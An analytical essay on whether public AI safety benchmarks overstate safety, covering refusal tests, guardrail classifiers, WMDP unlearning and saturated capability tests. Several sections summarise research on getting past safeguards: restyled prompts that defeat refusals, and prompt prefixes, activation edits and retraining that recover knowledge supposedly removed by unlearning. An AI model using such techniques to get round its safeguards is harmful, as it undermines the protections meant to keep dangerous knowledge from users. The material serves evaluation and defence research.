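A small drop in performance is not necessarily a good sign, because a classifier that guessed at random would show no drop. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard-8B where new attacks are likely, because Granite's performance fell so little. But over the whole test, Granite caught about half of the harmful prompts and misjudged about a third of the harmless ones.

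The differences among the strong guardrails are more informative. Qwen3Guard-8B beat Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B by about 6 points on the public prompts and lost to it by about 13 on the new ones. If the new prompts were just harder, the order would more likely have stayed the same, so Qwen3Guard-8B's training may have fitted the public prompts more closely. The two companies may also draw the line between harmful and harmless requests differently, and because there are few new prompts, each score on them has a margin of error of about 8 points.

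WildGuard and LlamaGuard are also the judges in *Safety for Whom?*. Young tested how well guardrails classify requests, not replies, so his results don't show that these two judge replies badly. But if a judge also depends on overt wording, it could pass a harmful reply written in neutral language, and the refusal test would overstate safety for a second reason.

### Exposure or difficulty

The main objection to both experiments is that the new prompts were also subtler than the public ones. Golchin and Wetter made the harmful purpose less obvious, and Young's new prompts mostly looked like ordinary professional questions. Even a model that had never seen a public test would probably refuse fewer of the new prompts than the old ones. The gap in refusals mixes the effects of exposure, harder prompts and an ordinary failure to generalise. Separating these causes would require new requests that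 match the public ones in difficulty and wording.

Young acknowledges that contamination cannot be proven, and that the gap could reflect a different mix of prompts, overfitting to a style, or real differences in ability. He also wrote the new prompts himself, and may have favoured attacks he expected to succeed. In one of his published examples, a person who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access a company's vendor database. Young's annotators agreed closely on which prompts were harmful, but without more context, many people would allow that question. If some of the new prompts were acceptable, the scores understate how well the guardrails did.

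*SoSBENCH* shows that a new test can produce alarming results for reasons unrelated to whether models have seen public tests. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 84.9% of its 3,000 prompts, and GPT-4.1 to 50.3%. But the prompts use specialised scientific terms that may be harder to recognise as dangerous, and the researchers looked for prompts that could get harmful answers from weaker models when building the test, so the high rates are partly a result of its design.

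This objection is about the cause of the gap. Whatever the cause, a developer who cited a 96% success rate on AdvBench as evidence of safety would be wrong about the revised requests. But the remedy depends on the cause. Hidden prompts would solve the problem if developers have trained on the listed requests, but if models have learned to refuse a style, hidden prompts in the same style would give the same inflated score.

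Whether public refusal tests make models look safer also depends on how people who want to misuse a model phrase their requests. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But most of those queries came from ordinary users, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody can say how much real misuse looks like AdvBench and how much looks like the subtler requests.

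### Public and hidden prompts in AILuminate

MLCommons' AILuminate comes closer to a clean comparison. Its suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as MLCommons needed, and MLCommons split them into a public Practice Test and a hidden Official Test. *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 prompts per language for each test. If the split was random, the two tests should be equally difficult, and a model that did better on the Practice Test probably did so because of exposure to its prompts.

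MLCommons doesn't seem to have published such a comparison. The practice half is also less exposed than its name suggests, because MLCommons openly released only a tenth of it as a demonstration set and provides the rest on request. But MLCommons intends people to use the practice prompts for in-house testing and as "seeds and inspiration" for new ones, so some optimization is likely.

Comparing the two scores would detect memorised requests, but even a perfect match would not rule out reliance on surface cues. The same suppliers wrote both halves to the same specification, so a model that had learned the style of the practice prompts would also do well on the hidden ones.

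Results from newer models suggest a similar problem. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested 31 frontier models from 11 developers on AILuminate prompts and on restyled versions with the same harmful aim. The models complied with 3.84% of the original prompts and about 55% of the restyled ones. The reassuringly low rate on the originals was almost the same as the AdvBench rate for Golchin and Wetter's ten models, and it was about as misleading.

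The increase ranged from 14 points for Anthropic's models to 72.5 for Moonshot AI's. Anthropic's models complied with 16.73% of the restyled requests, while several other developers' models complied with more than 65%. Some models refused most of the restyled requests, so it must have been possible to recognise them as harmful. But the experiment can't separate exposure from generalisation, because Anthropic's models may be better at spotting harm or more inclined to refuse anything strange.

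Hidden prompts also become less useful over time. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's servers has to send the developer every prompt, which the developer can keep. MLCommons holds prompts in reserve and plans to replace those that no longer distinguish between models. It reports that AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity on BenchRisk, a framework for assessing benchmark quality, while the median for 26 benchmarks was 5. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a project with MLCommons and others to test a Gemini model against confidential benchmarks in a "privacy-preserving environment".

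### The reply that training on public prompts can work

Training on public prompts can also make a model safer, because a model trained to refuse hundreds of harmful requests may learn to refuse others. MLCommons publishes practice prompts partly so that developers can improve their systems. Even refusal that depends on overt wording helps if some people who misuse chatbots ask bluntly.

Economic theory on the subject also focuses on whether developers respond to a public test by gaming it or by improving their AI models. Truong and colleagues review several economic models in which an evaluator sets a test and a developer decides how to respond. Openness can have advantages if the developer's efforts produce real improvement, but in most of the economic models, some secrecy is better because it discourages gaming.

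There is little direct evidence that refusal carries over to new prompts. *BioTIER* describes FalseReject, which combines a test with training material across 44 safety categories. Training on it reduced unnecessary refusals without making models less safe, so published material can teach a model more than a reflex to refuse. Anthropic's results on the restyled AILuminate prompts show that refusal can extend to unfamiliar styles, but they don't show that public prompts taught the models to do this. The results for the ten models in *Intent Laundering* suggest that for many models, refusal extends to other blunt requests but to few other kinds.

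Training on a public list can inflate a model's score even when it also makes the model safer. In the earlier example, training on 80 of the 100 requests on a public list gave a score of 0.94 to a model that would refuse only 70% of fresh requests. Suppose the same training had also raised its refusal rate on fresh requests to 90%. Its public score would then be 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.98. That score would still be too high, but by 8 points instead of 24, and the model would be safer. An evaluator would have trouble telling the two cases apart because the public scores differ by only 4 points, although one model would comply with 30% of fresh harmful requests and the other with 10%.

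## WMDP as both a danger measure and a training target

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is the clearest case of a capability test that can make a model look safer than it is. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released the quiz in *The WMDP Benchmark* as both a measure of hazardous knowledge and a target for unlearning. When a developer trains a model to score low on it, WMDP becomes a safeguard test.

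### What WMDP contains

WMDP has 3,668 questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The first release had 4,157 questions, according to *The WMDP Benchmark*, the announcement by the Center for AI Safety, which convened the project.

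The questions cover knowledge that comes before the dangerous information, is closely related to it or forms one part of it, but not how to make a weapon. The assumption is that a model with this knowledge probably has the dangerous knowledge too, and that a developer who removes this knowledge will also remove much of the dangerous knowledge.

Experts flagged questions they considered sensitive, and the team dropped them. Two more specialists then checked every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the whole set for compliance with US export controls. This process removed 122 sensitive biology questions, which the team kept as a private set.

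Li and colleagues published the rest because the existing tests were private, narrow and often run by hand. Outside researchers couldn't use them to develop protections, and a low score on a few specific tasks did not show that a model was safe in general.

The WMDP paper's case for the quiz as a danger measure depends on what a low score means. It states that models with low scores "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". A high score is less informative, since a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan. This difference between low and high scores also supports the safe-side argument.

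### Why training weakens a low score

If a model hasn't been trained to fail a test, a low score most likely means that it lacks the knowledge tested. As an invented example, suppose that half of all models have the knowledge, that every model without it scores low, and that 5% of the models with it also score low, perhaps because they refuse to answer. A low-scoring model then has about a 95% chance of lacking the knowledge. If developers train all these models to score low, and the training hides the knowledge in 90% of the models that have it without removing it, that chance falls to about 53%. A low score is weaker evidence of missing knowledge whenever training can lower the score without removing the knowledge.

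The formula for inflated scores has a counterpart here. Let *a* now be the score a model would get if nothing blocked its knowledge, and let *b* be the share of questions on which training has blocked it, so that the model can only guess. A guess is right a quarter of the time, so the public score is

S = (1 − b)a + 0.25b = a − b(a − 0.25).

If training blocks 90% of the questions, a model that could score 0.80 drops to just over 0.30, and one that could score 0.40 drops to about 0.27. Their scores are now almost the same, although the first model knows far more. Hidden knowledge therefore causes the largest underestimates for the most capable models, which could do the most harm. Leaked answers, by contrast, raise those models' scores the least.

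### How RMU works

Li and colleagues released an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), along with the quiz. RMU replaced CUT, a similar method from the first release.

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns the text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next. RMU starts with two copies of a model and changes only one of them. When the changed copy reads hazardous text, RMU trains it to produce unusually large activations in a random direction at one chosen layer, which the later layers can't interpret. When it reads ordinary text, RMU trains it to produce the same activations as the untouched copy. The training minimises the sum

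L = L_forget + αL_retain.

L_forget is the average squared distance between the changed copy's activations on hazardous text and the large random target. L_retain is the average squared distance between the two copies' activations on ordinary text. The number α sets how much weight training gives to preserving ordinary abilities. In practice, RMU adjusts only three layers.

RMU trained on hazardous text related to the WMDP questions, not on the questions themselves. For biology, the text came from research papers, including those used to write the questions. For cybersecurity, it came from GitHub passages that the team filtered for relevance to WMDP. WMDP was therefore an optimization target, but the training couldn't simply teach the model wrong answers to particular questions. Li and colleagues did not apply RMU to chemistry because they were not sure that the benefit would outweigh the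 loss of useful knowledge.

RMU lowered three open models' scores on the biology and cybersecurity questions to close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed.

| Model | Biology, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
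| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

RMU suppressed introductory material in neighbouring subjects along with the hazardous material, but the overall MMLU score doesn't show this clearly. Zephyr's score on the MMLU virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, and its computer security score fell from 65% to 45%.

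Li and colleagues also tested Zephyr on the 122 private questions. Its accuracy was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that RMU had not merely fitted the published questions. It is weaker evidence that the knowledge was gone, because a model that can't process dangerous biology will fail public and private questions alike.

In other checks for hidden knowledge, simple classifiers trained to read the answers from the model's activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for prompts that would break the protection failed on the protected Yi-34B after 2,500 steps, although it had needed fewer than 50 on the original model. But this search covered only one question from each subject.

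Li and colleagues also applied RMU to another small model and then retrained it on the hazardous cybersecurity text, after which its WMDP score recovered. They acknowledged that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, but argued that retraining was outside the threat they had in mind, since a company that keeps its model on its own servers can apply unlearning just before users get access. The experiment couldn't show whether the knowledge had survived RMU, because the retraining text might have taught it again.

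### Attempts to recover the knowledge

Later researchers designed experiments to distinguish remembering from relearning. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) took the published RMU version of Zephyr and tried to restore its biology score. They compared it with two versions they had trained themselves. One used negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that pushes a model away from unwanted answers. The other used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of safety training, to teach the model to refuse.

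Some of their methods did not change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. One edited the activations while the model was answering, and another put specially chosen text before the question. A different method briefly retrained the model on harmless text from neighbouring subjects. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, on which the original Zephyr scored 64.4%.

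| Training | Before any attack | Text before the question | Edited activations | Retraining on ten harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 64.7% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 45.1% | 52.7% |
| DPO (refusal) | 27.9% | 49.0% | 50.7% | 57.0% |

Before any attack, the three scores differed by only two points, and the model trained to refuse had the lowest. The attacks recovered much of the lost accuracy in every case, and retraining on 1,000 harmless examples restored it fully for all three. An evaluator who saw only the scores from before the attacks might wrongly conclude that refusal training had removed the most knowledge. NPO held up best against most of the attacks, but it damaged general knowledge more than RMU did.

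Łucki and colleagues conclude that these unlearning methods share the weaknesses of ordinary safety training. Unlearning is meant to let a developer argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability (an inability argument), but if the knowledge is still in the weights, the developer can argue only that safeguards prevent its use (a safeguard argument).

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ruled out new learning more neatly. They collected independent facts, so that knowing some would not help anyone guess the rest. After a model had supposedly unlearned all of them, they retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. This retraining could encourage the model to answer but could not teach it the tested answers. If accuracy on the remaining fifth rose back towards its old level, the model must have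 kept the knowledge.

They ran this test mainly on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, with RMU and two other unlearning methods. One set of facts came from a version of WMDP that left out questions that tested skills or relied on the same information as other questions. Another was the dates of twentieth-century events, and a third drew on MMLU subjects with little overlap. When unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy on facts learned in its original training, under every method.

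The 88% is a ratio of raw accuracies, so it includes correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% on a four-option quiz. An unlearned model that had lost all the relevant knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 42%. A model with a recovery rate of 88% would score 52.8%, about 79% of the way from guessing to the original score, so it would still have most of the knowledge.

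Researchers sometimes test unlearning by teaching a model invented facts in a short extra round of training and then trying to remove them. Deeb and Roger did this with made-up birthdays and found that such tests may be too easy, and so may overestimate how well unlearning works on knowledge from the original training, which is the kind that matters for weapons.

An online discussion of this work raised an objection to the retraining method. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger describes current unlearning methods as much closer to refusal training than to removal. One commenter imagined removing everything about Harry Potter from a model. This might leave a gap so specific that, after a little retraining on related material, the model could fill in the rest. The knowledge would then seem to have been hidden when it had actually been removed. Roger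 replied that a gap so easily filled would offer little assurance, since a person trying to misuse the model could fill it too. His reply is persuasive as a point about safety, though it leaves open what "removed" means.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, removed the answer options from 70 WMDP questions and had a language model rate the written replies. The original Zephyr model averaged 5.92. Three unlearning methods, not including RMU, lowered the average to between 1 and 1.67. Hu and colleagues then retrained the unlearned models on general background written from public articles, after making sure it contained no direct answers to the test questions. The averages rose to between 5.08 and 5.2.

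Their experiments on other material suggest that deeper unlearning helps. Unlearning invented authors and the Harry Potter books for longer made the missing names harder to recover. But heavier unlearning also tends to damage a model's other abilities, as the results for NPO show, so a developer can't simply keep unlearning until the knowledge is gone.

#### Whether a recovered answer is real knowledge

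A restored score does not always mean that the model has become useful again. Łucki and colleagues found that adding text before questions could make the RMU model talk normally, but its replies were "often incorrect and overconfident". Some of the text that worked best on the multiple-choice questions did not restore normal conversation at all. The rating in the study by Hu and colleagues reflects a reply's relevance to the question, so a highly rated reply can still be wrong.

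Multiple-choice scores can also recover for reasons that have little to do with biology. Someone who always picks the longest option on WMDP's biology questions gets 46% of them right. Unlearning may disrupt a model's ability to use such tricks, and an attack may restore it, so a rise from 30% to 46% could reflect recovered test-taking skill. This might explain much of the gain for NPO, which reached between 45% and 53% in the table. It explains RMU's recovery less well, because RMU's score returned to the original level, and it hardly applies to Deeb and Roger's dates, where no option stands out by its length.

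The practical risk depends on what kind of access people have to the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it. Hu and colleagues point out that customers can sometimes retrain a closed model too, through a service the developer offers. Without such a service, most attackers can only type prompts. The low WMDP score may then accurately reflect what ordinary users can get from the model, though it is still a poor measure of what the model knows.

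### Fitting a method to the test

*LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker et al., 2024) argues more broadly that researchers can design methods that overfit to a benchmark's test queries. WMDP is vulnerable to this because its questions are a proxy for a larger body of hazardous knowledge whose limits nobody has defined. A method could lower the score by removing all of that knowledge, removing only the parts the questions cover, or making the model fail whenever a prompt resembles a WMDP question. Researchers who try many methods and publish the one with the lowest score have no reason to prefer removing all of it, which is the hardest option.

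The evidence on RMU supports part of this criticism. The private questions suggest that RMU's effect extended beyond the public items. But those questions had the same format and came from the same project, so they could not show whether RMU had removed the knowledge or made the model fail generally on biology that looks dangerous. Attacks and retraining could distinguish the two. As with refusal tests, more hidden questions of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

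### Filtering the training data

The best reply to the critics is that a public target can also lead to real removal of dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used WMDP to decide what a model should never learn. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on the same text without documents about dangerous biology.

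The team built the filter partly from the papers that accompany WMDP, which RMU also uses as its hazardous text. A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from these papers. The strictest filter dropped any document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

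O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, or pieces of words. The models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best existing safeguards that developers add after training. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The result is especially strong because the retraining text included the papers behind the test questions.

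One of the safeguards they used for comparison was circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Before any retraining, circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on the multiple-choice questions than filtering did, so an evaluator who trusted the public score would have preferred it. But it offered much less protection, because it quickly stopped working after retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same retraining had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

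O'Brien and colleagues also considered whether the filtered models did badly because they had been trained on fewer multiple-choice questions. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 100,000 more such questions, after removing any with terms on the filter's list. Both improved by about 2 points, and the filtered model stayed about 10 points behind, so a lack of training on the format doesn't explain the gap.

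#### The limits of filtering

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. Circuit breaking helped because it interfered with the model's ability to use the passage, and combining it with filtering worked better than either method alone. But no defence they tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with a supplied passage.

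The paper describes 10,000 steps as modest in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. It describes good training material as harder to obtain. The models were small and had not been trained as chatbots, so the results may not carry over to leading systems.

The WMDP project supplied much of the material for the filter, the text for the retraining attack and the questions for the final test. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can remove what WMDP covers, but provides less evidence about hazardous biology that WMDP leaves out. The filter is unlikely to fit WMDP too narrowly, because its long list of terms includes a great deal of ordinary virology and immunology. Still, questions from experts who had not seen the WMDP papers would be a better check.

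These results suggest that publication alone doesn't make a low score meaningless. RMU and the filter relied on much of the same biology material, and their developers measured success with the same public questions. But RMU tried to suppress knowledge a model already had, whereas filtering kept the model from learning most of it in the first place. A WMDP score doesn't show which of these happened, but a retraining test can.

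### Questions that models can answer without reading them

O'Brien and colleagues found another problem with WMDP. They gave three language models the four answer options for each biology question without the question itself. The models chose the right option between 50% and 55% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.81%). If they had been guessing independently, all three would have been right on only about 20.

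This flaw is separate from exposure, because a secret test with the same options would have it too. The correct option is often longer than the others, or is the only one that sounds like a careful scientific statement. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for the scores. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest of the three models, and Meta reports that its training data ended in December 2023, before WMDP came out in March 2024.

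Shortcuts also affect the score in the opposite direction to unlearning, by raising it. They let a model that knows little biology score well above 25%, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. They also make real removal of knowledge look incomplete, as the results for the filtered models show.

| Model | All biology questions | The 405 shortcut questions | The other 868 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
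| No filter | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strict filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Milder filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

The model with the strict filter scores nearly 15 points above chance on the full set, but less than 10 points above chance without the shortcut questions. When O'Brien and colleagues had models judge each option separately, so that they couldn't compare options, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

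"Shortcut" may be too strong a word for some of these questions, however. The strict filter lowered scores on them by 24 points, compared with fewer than 9 on the rest, and filtering out biology should not have affected them if they required none. A model that knows some virology may be able to recognise the only true statement among four without seeing the question. Part of the success on these questions therefore comes from knowledge, and an evaluator who drops them all loses some information about what a model knows.

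The shortcuts also give a rough idea of how a model without the relevant knowledge would score on WMDP. The filtered models, which had never learned most of the material, scored about 40% on the full biology set. RMU models scored between 31% and 34%, even though other researchers showed that at least one of them still had the knowledge. The comparison is loose because the models differ in size and training. But a model that only lacked the facts could still use the clues in the options. A score close to 25%, the level expected from guessing, therefore suggests that something has disrupted the model's ability to answer, so the lowest scores on this test are not the best evidence that the knowledge is gone.

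### How to read a developer's WMDP score

As a measure of capability, WMDP's biology section leaves little room for higher scores. GPT-4 scored 82.2% in Li and colleagues' 2024 results, and even small open models now do well. O'Brien and colleagues measured 72.43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 63.86% for Google's instruction-trained Gemma 3 4B. On the 868 questions without the known shortcuts, these scores fell to 64.63% and 53.69%. Readers can therefore learn little from a new model's high score about how it differs from much weaker ones.

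WMDP is now more informative as a test of safeguards than as a measure of danger, if the developer reports more than the score. EleutherAI, the research group that trained the models for *Deep Ignorance*, published results for the full question set, the set without shortcuts, the separate-option format and the retraining attacks. It also released the models, so other people can try stronger attacks.

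Larger developers have disclosed much less about comparable work. O'Brien and colleagues list several, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, that had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data by 2025. None had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. If one of these companies reported a low WMDP score for a filtered model, outsiders would need the retraining results to tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or had only stopped showing it.

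## The case that an inflated danger score gives no protection

A high score on a capability test protects people only if someone believes it and responds, for instance by adding safeguards or delaying a release. The argument that inflated scores err on the side of safety assumes that this will happen. But once evaluators know that a test's answers are online, they can attribute any high score, even an accurate one, to the model having trained on those answers. On this view, public answers cause false alarms and then give people a reason to dismiss accurate warnings.

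### From a leaked answer key to an ignored warning

Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and all 10 score above the danger threshold on a virology quiz. While the quiz is secret, 5 of the 90 safe models also score above the threshold, so a model with a high score has a 67% chance of being dangerous. Then the answers leak, and 45 of the safe models score above the threshold. The dangerous models score no lower than before, but a model with a high score now has only an 18% chance of being dangerous. A developer that adds safeguards only when a model is more likely dangerous than safe would guard all 10 dangerous models before the leak and none of them after it.

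These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the argument's two conditions. The developer has to know about the leak, because otherwise it would keep guarding every model with a high score, 45 of them needlessly. It also has to require fairly strong evidence before adding safeguards. A developer that adds them at a 10% chance of danger would still guard all ten dangerous models after the leak.

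It is also easy to discount a score too much, since the right discount depends on how much the leak raised the score, and often nobody knows. Ho and Berg mention the argument that AI developers have an incentive to underreport biological risk, because a finding of danger creates extra safety work. Such a developer could conveniently blame a high score on contamination, which is plausible and hard to disprove.

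Exposure can hide a real increase in danger even from people who take every score at face value. In the formula S = m + (1 − m)a, the memorised items add the same amount however capable the model is, so a rise in *a* raises *S* by only (1 − m) times as much. Suppose two successive models have each memorised half of a quiz. The older one would score 0.60 on fresh items and the newer one 0.80, but their public scores are 0.80 and 0.90, so the quiz shows an improvement of 0.10 instead of 0.20.

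An economic model by Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, contains a similar factor. They define how well a test item separates strong models from weaker ones as

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

where θ is the item's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z* is the item's exposure on a scale from 0 to 1. The function φ is highest when difficulty and ability match. An item therefore loses value as models outgrow it and also as its answer spreads. Esposito and Zhang assume this relationship and do not measure it. They also expect easy items to leak more often than hard ones, in which case leaks mostly damage items that strong models could answer anyway.

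### Tests at their ceiling

A test is saturated when several models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of this in nearly half of 60 widely used tests.

Developers' biology testing relied heavily on the kind of test that saturates. In June 2025, closed questions with automatic grading made up about 40% of Anthropic's ten biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's four and 80% of Google DeepMind's five, according to Ho and Berg. Four of the other developers in the review had released no information about whether they tested for biological risk. On most of the public tests, models scored below human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them by mid-2025.

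A test can't measure further improvement once models reach its maximum score. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved about 100% of Cybench when it had 30 attempts at each challenge, and a successor twice as good at hacking would score about the same. Anthropic concluded that its existing hacking tests could no longer track progress. Leaked walkthroughs probably explain little of Opus 4.6's score, given how few solutions CAISI and Milner and colleagues traced to them. Models would eventually have reached the maximum score on Cybench even if nobody had published the test.

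Developers sometimes call a test saturated too early. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 called the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) saturated because models had passed the average expert score. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, since even o3's record score was far from the maximum. Comparing models with experts is less useful once models score higher, but the test can still show improvement until scores approach the maximum. The best VCT score in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is 59%. Another developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still includes the VCT among its biology tests.

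However, VCT can no longer reliably rank Anthropic's newest models. On an updated version of the test, Claude Mythos 5 scored 59% and Claude Opus 5 scored 55%. On the older version, Opus 5 led 59% to 56%. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful.

Even when every model gets the right answers, their working may show which is more capable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested this on tasks that the three strongest earlier models had all solved, including some from Cybench. The researchers kept only the new models' correct solutions, had a language model compare solutions in pairs, and used the comparisons to predict how capable each new model would be on harder tasks. The error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as capable as the average earlier one.

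This method is a useful alternative to dismissing a saturated test, but it failed when progress was abrupt, which is when a warning would matter most. When the researchers calibrated it on models from late 2024, it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

### How developers have treated high scores

High scores have often not changed developers' conclusions. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman examined the reports on OpenAI's o3, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4. His main criticism is that the companies published strong results on tests of dangerous abilities and then called the models safe, usually without explaining why.

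OpenAI reported four tests of o3's biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 matched or beat human experts on three of them, and OpenAI described the fourth as "reaching saturation". OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and it did not explain what result would have led to a different conclusion. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison.

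Anthropic's treatment of LAB-Bench fits the discounting argument more closely. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, it called its LAB-Bench test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, the Claude 4 report did not mention this and simply stated that the new models were below the threshold.

Stein-Perlman acknowledges that some of the decisions he criticises may have been justified for reasons the companies didn't publish. One reader of his post defended the high thresholds, arguing that existing tests reveal little about practical usefulness because they don't require long-term memory or continuous learning. But a company that believes this could say so in its report and specify what result would count as dangerous.

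#### Scores that led to more testing or judgement

When a model scores too high for its developer to argue that it is incapable of causing harm, the developer can add protections, as proponents of the safe-side argument expect, or look for other evidence that the model is safe.

Anthropic had set scores on AI research tasks below which it could easily rule out that a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. Anthropic reasoned that the tests used short tasks while the job requires sustained work on long ones, so it relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully automate such a job with current or near-future tools. Anthropic also prepared a report on the risk of the model sabotaging work, because it did not want to depend on such a subjective judgement.

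In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model under its existing protections but thought the system for reaching that decision had broken down. He objected that the formal tests no longer provided much information and that "vibes" had replaced them.

A more recent case is a test of whether a model can run a deceptive political campaign on simulated social media. A version of Claude Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher danger level for manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the scores were near the test's ceiling and because Claude simulated the targets, so the test could not show whether real people would come to trust the model. The fully trained model refused the tasks, and Anthropic said it was improving its protections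 while it developed a more realistic test.

#### Scores that developers acted on

Biology scores have had more effect. Claude Mythos 5.1 exceeded Anthropic's threshold on two long virology tasks and scored far above the expert average on VCT. Anthropic took these results as support for treating the model as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and applied the corresponding protections. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the system card for a biology model, reports results that met the company's "High" threshold but not its "Critical" one. According to *BioTIER*, Gemini 3 Pro reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the company deployed precautionary mitigations. Anthropic had also activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

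Once a developer has treated one model as dangerous, it may treat stronger successors the same way, so their scores on the same tests matter less. Anthropic applied this reasoning to Mythos 5.1. Discounting scores then matters mainly at the next threshold, which Anthropic defines as the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons.

At that threshold, Anthropic uses unpublished tests, so it is confident that contamination hasn't affected the results. In one of them, a model has to work out how RNA sequences relate to an unknown measurement and then design sequences that score better on it. Mythos 5.1 passed the 75th percentile of 57 human participants on both prediction and design. Even with these high scores on an unpublished test, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, because people who worked with it found its original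 ideas weak and its strategic judgement poor.

Developers in these cases mostly cited saturation and the gap between tests and real tasks. OpenAI omitted scores for a gpt-oss version that had trained on the test's hacking challenges, which is still the clearest example of a developer setting a result aside because of exposure. Exposure could add to developers' doubts about high scores, but they had plenty of other reasons to doubt them.

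### Why a high quiz score may deserve a discount

A laboratory experiment gives developers some reason to be cautious about high biology scores. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers chose these models partly for their scores on VCT and similar tests, and ran them without safety classifiers.

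Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory.

Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed all the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that 40.4% would succeed with AI and 18.8% without it. Models that could outscore expert virologists on a written test did not clearly help novices complete the core tasks.

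Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to ask the right questions or notice wrong answers. Models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

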